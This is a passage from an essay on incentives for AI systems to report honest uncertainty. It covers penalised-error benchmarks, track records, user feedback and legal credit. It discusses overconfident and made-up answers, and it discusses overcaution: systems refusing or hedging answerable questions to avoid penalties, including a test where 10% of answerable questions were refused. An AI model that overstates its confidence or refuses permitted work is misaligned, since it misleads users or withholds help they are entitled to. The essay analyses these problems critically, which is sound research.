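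A single threshold is cruder, but it can still help. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. But "I don't know" discards information. For example, a firm that can cheaply arrange a second supplier would want to know that on-time delivery is only 60% likely, and it can't learn that from a refusal.

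Developers who prefer words can also make them scoreable. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) had models choose among ten phrases, each with a fixed range, such as 60–70% for "likely" and 30–40% for "unlikely". A tester could score each phrase as the midpoint of its range. Users would still need to see the range, because many people read "unlikely" as about 20%.

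### Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers

Some recent benchmarks no longer score a wrong answer and a refusal the same way. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that deducts points for wrong answers but not for refusals. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), reports accuracy, a net score (right minus wrong answers) and a "hallucination rate". The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all, out of those it didn't get right.

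The ranking depends on which figure people look at. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54 compared with Fable's 46. The published figures imply that Fable answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and Carbon about 5%. From these shares, we can estimate how the two would compare under a heavier penalty:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
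|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong answers | 5% | 22% |
| Score with no penalty | 59 | 68 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 45 | 2 |

Either model might decline more often if the question stated the heavier penalty, so the last row describes only how they behaved on this test.

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, guessing still raises the expected score whenever confidence is above 50%. An earlier model, Claude Fable 5, topped the index despite ranking only 15th at avoiding wrong answers, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a news article. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of 4, which raises that threshold to 80%. It tests products that answer questions from a collection of documents, and doesn't tell the providers about the penalty. The results therefore show how cautious a product is with ordinary users, who rarely state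 a penalty. Stating the penalty would instead test whether the product can adjust its caution to the stakes.

Developers have begun to publish how often their models answer wrongly or decline to answer. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes its tests of the model, Anthropic reports that the model declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. A developer that reported only accuracy could have presented the same change as an improvement.

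These benchmarks may be gaining influence. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues quoted that year's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which said hallucination benchmarks had "struggled to gain traction". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes AA-Omniscience in its section on factuality. It is less clear whether a good result on such a benchmark sells more software than one on a reasoning or coding test.

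Most of these tests also concern facts that someone already knows. A system could learn to decline obscure history questions and still be overconfident about next Friday's deliveries. To test forecasts, evaluators have to collect the system's probabilities before the events and wait for the outcomes.

### Publishing a track record

The payoff model suggests that developers would exaggerate less if someone checked more of their systems' answers and was at least as likely to check confident answers as others. A published track record could meet both conditions. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact describes one kind of record it is building, a public benchmark of leading models' answers that outsiders can audit.

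Pooling records also makes small exaggerations easier to detect. If events that a system calls 75% likely happen 70% of the time, it takes about 336 forecasts for the gap to exceed two standard errors. A single customer may never collect that many, but a developer or independent tester can combine results from thousands of customers.

The record also has to include the questions a system declined to answer. Otherwise a developer could improve its figures by having the system answer only easy questions. A developer that chooses its own questions could also publish a calibrated record on weather and leave out medicine, so an outside auditor should choose them, or at least set the rules for choosing them before the outcomes are known.

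Publishing a system's errors won't change its developer's incentives if customers choose the most confident system anyway. A large customer could solve this by agreeing in its contract to pay a bonus based on Brier scores, and by scoring every vague answer as a 50% forecast.

### Showing feedback to users

A developer could show users how earlier answers turned out. When a shipment is late, the assistant could remind the firm that it had given a 90% chance of on-time delivery, and add that 88% of the last 500 shipments given that chance had arrived on time. The track record matters because a user who saw only the latest failure might punish a calibrated system.

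Feedback can also mislead users, who may trust an AI too much after a run of right answers and too little after some wrong ones. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to correct both mistakes. Their AI gave reasons for its answer when a user's trust was low and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. Giving the same explanations every time worked less well. In one condition, reasons for doubt made decisions worse when people with high trust saw them on every question.

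The method depends on knowing how much a person trusts the system. The researchers asked people after every decision, and found that they couldn't accurately predict low and high trust from behaviour alone. Supporting explanations helped most when the AI was overconfident, because its users had become too suspicious of its correct answers. A developer could misuse the same explanations to win back trust that its system had deservedly lost, which would weaken the penalty for exaggeration.

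### Giving legal credit for honest uncertainty

Courts or legislatures could treat accurate uncertainty as evidence of reasonable care. A developer might have to show that its system gave a probability or a specific reason for doubt with the answer, and that similar estimates had proved well calibrated. A standard notice that AI makes mistakes would not count. In the payoff model, this rule would reduce the penalty for wrong answers given with honest uncertainty but not for vague wrong answers, so fewer developers would choose vague wording such as "probably".

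Without some protection, keeping records can be risky for a developer. If it finds that its system is overconfident and keeps selling it unchanged, it has created evidence against itself. It might prefer not to check, just as American intelligence agencies have resisted collecting data on their accuracy. A legislature could remove this temptation by giving credit only to developers that test their systems and correct or disclose what they find.

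The credit would disadvantage people harmed when an honest forecast fails. If a calibrated system gives a patient a 10% chance of a serious illness and the patient has it, the developer may have done nothing wrong, but the patient still bears the loss. Legislators could limit the credit to claims based on carelessness and let people seek compensation in other ways. Courts would also need experts to judge calibration, which would make small claims like Moffatt's expensive.

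### The risk of hedging everything

The most serious objection to these remedies is that developers might avoid penalties by making their systems useless. For example, a chatbot that answers every medical question with "I can't be sure, ask a doctor" is never confidently wrong.

Liability makes developers more likely to withhold useful answers, because they pay for harmful answers but receive only part of the value of helpful ones. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 dollar to the user and a wrong one costs the user 1 dollar. The user would want an answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If the developer earns 10 cents from each right answer and has to pay the full dollar for each wrong one, it should have the system answer only when the system is at least 91% sure.

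Some benchmarks would reward a system for refusing to answer. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that don't exist and counts any answer other than a refusal as an error, so a system that refused everything would get a perfect score. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* ran a similar test on 57 models with 200 invented species, and explicitly allowed "NA" as an answer. The models made up an answer 34% of the time overall, with rates ranging from 0.5% to 92% across models. This range suggests that developers have considerable influence over the behaviour. However, a test with only impossible questions can't distinguish a system that refuses only when it doesn't have the answer from one that refuses too readily.

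Testers can detect excessive caution by including questions with known answers. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a small test in which instructions to decline when evidence was missing eliminated wrong answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but both models also refused 10% of the questions they could have answered. The AA-Omniscience benchmark discourages blanket refusal by giving a system that never answers a net score of zero. Hedging correct answers does similar harm, because users then ignore some of them.

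A related objection is that no single penalty suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the capacity of a lift. A penalty of 9 might be too low for the lift and far too high for a student brainstorming ideas. Where mistakes are easy to catch, as when an automatic test rejects faulty code, it makes sense to reward a system for trying. Reporting a probability avoids much of this problem, because each user can decide how sure the system must be before they rely on its answer. This works only if the probability is accurate and the user knows how to use it.
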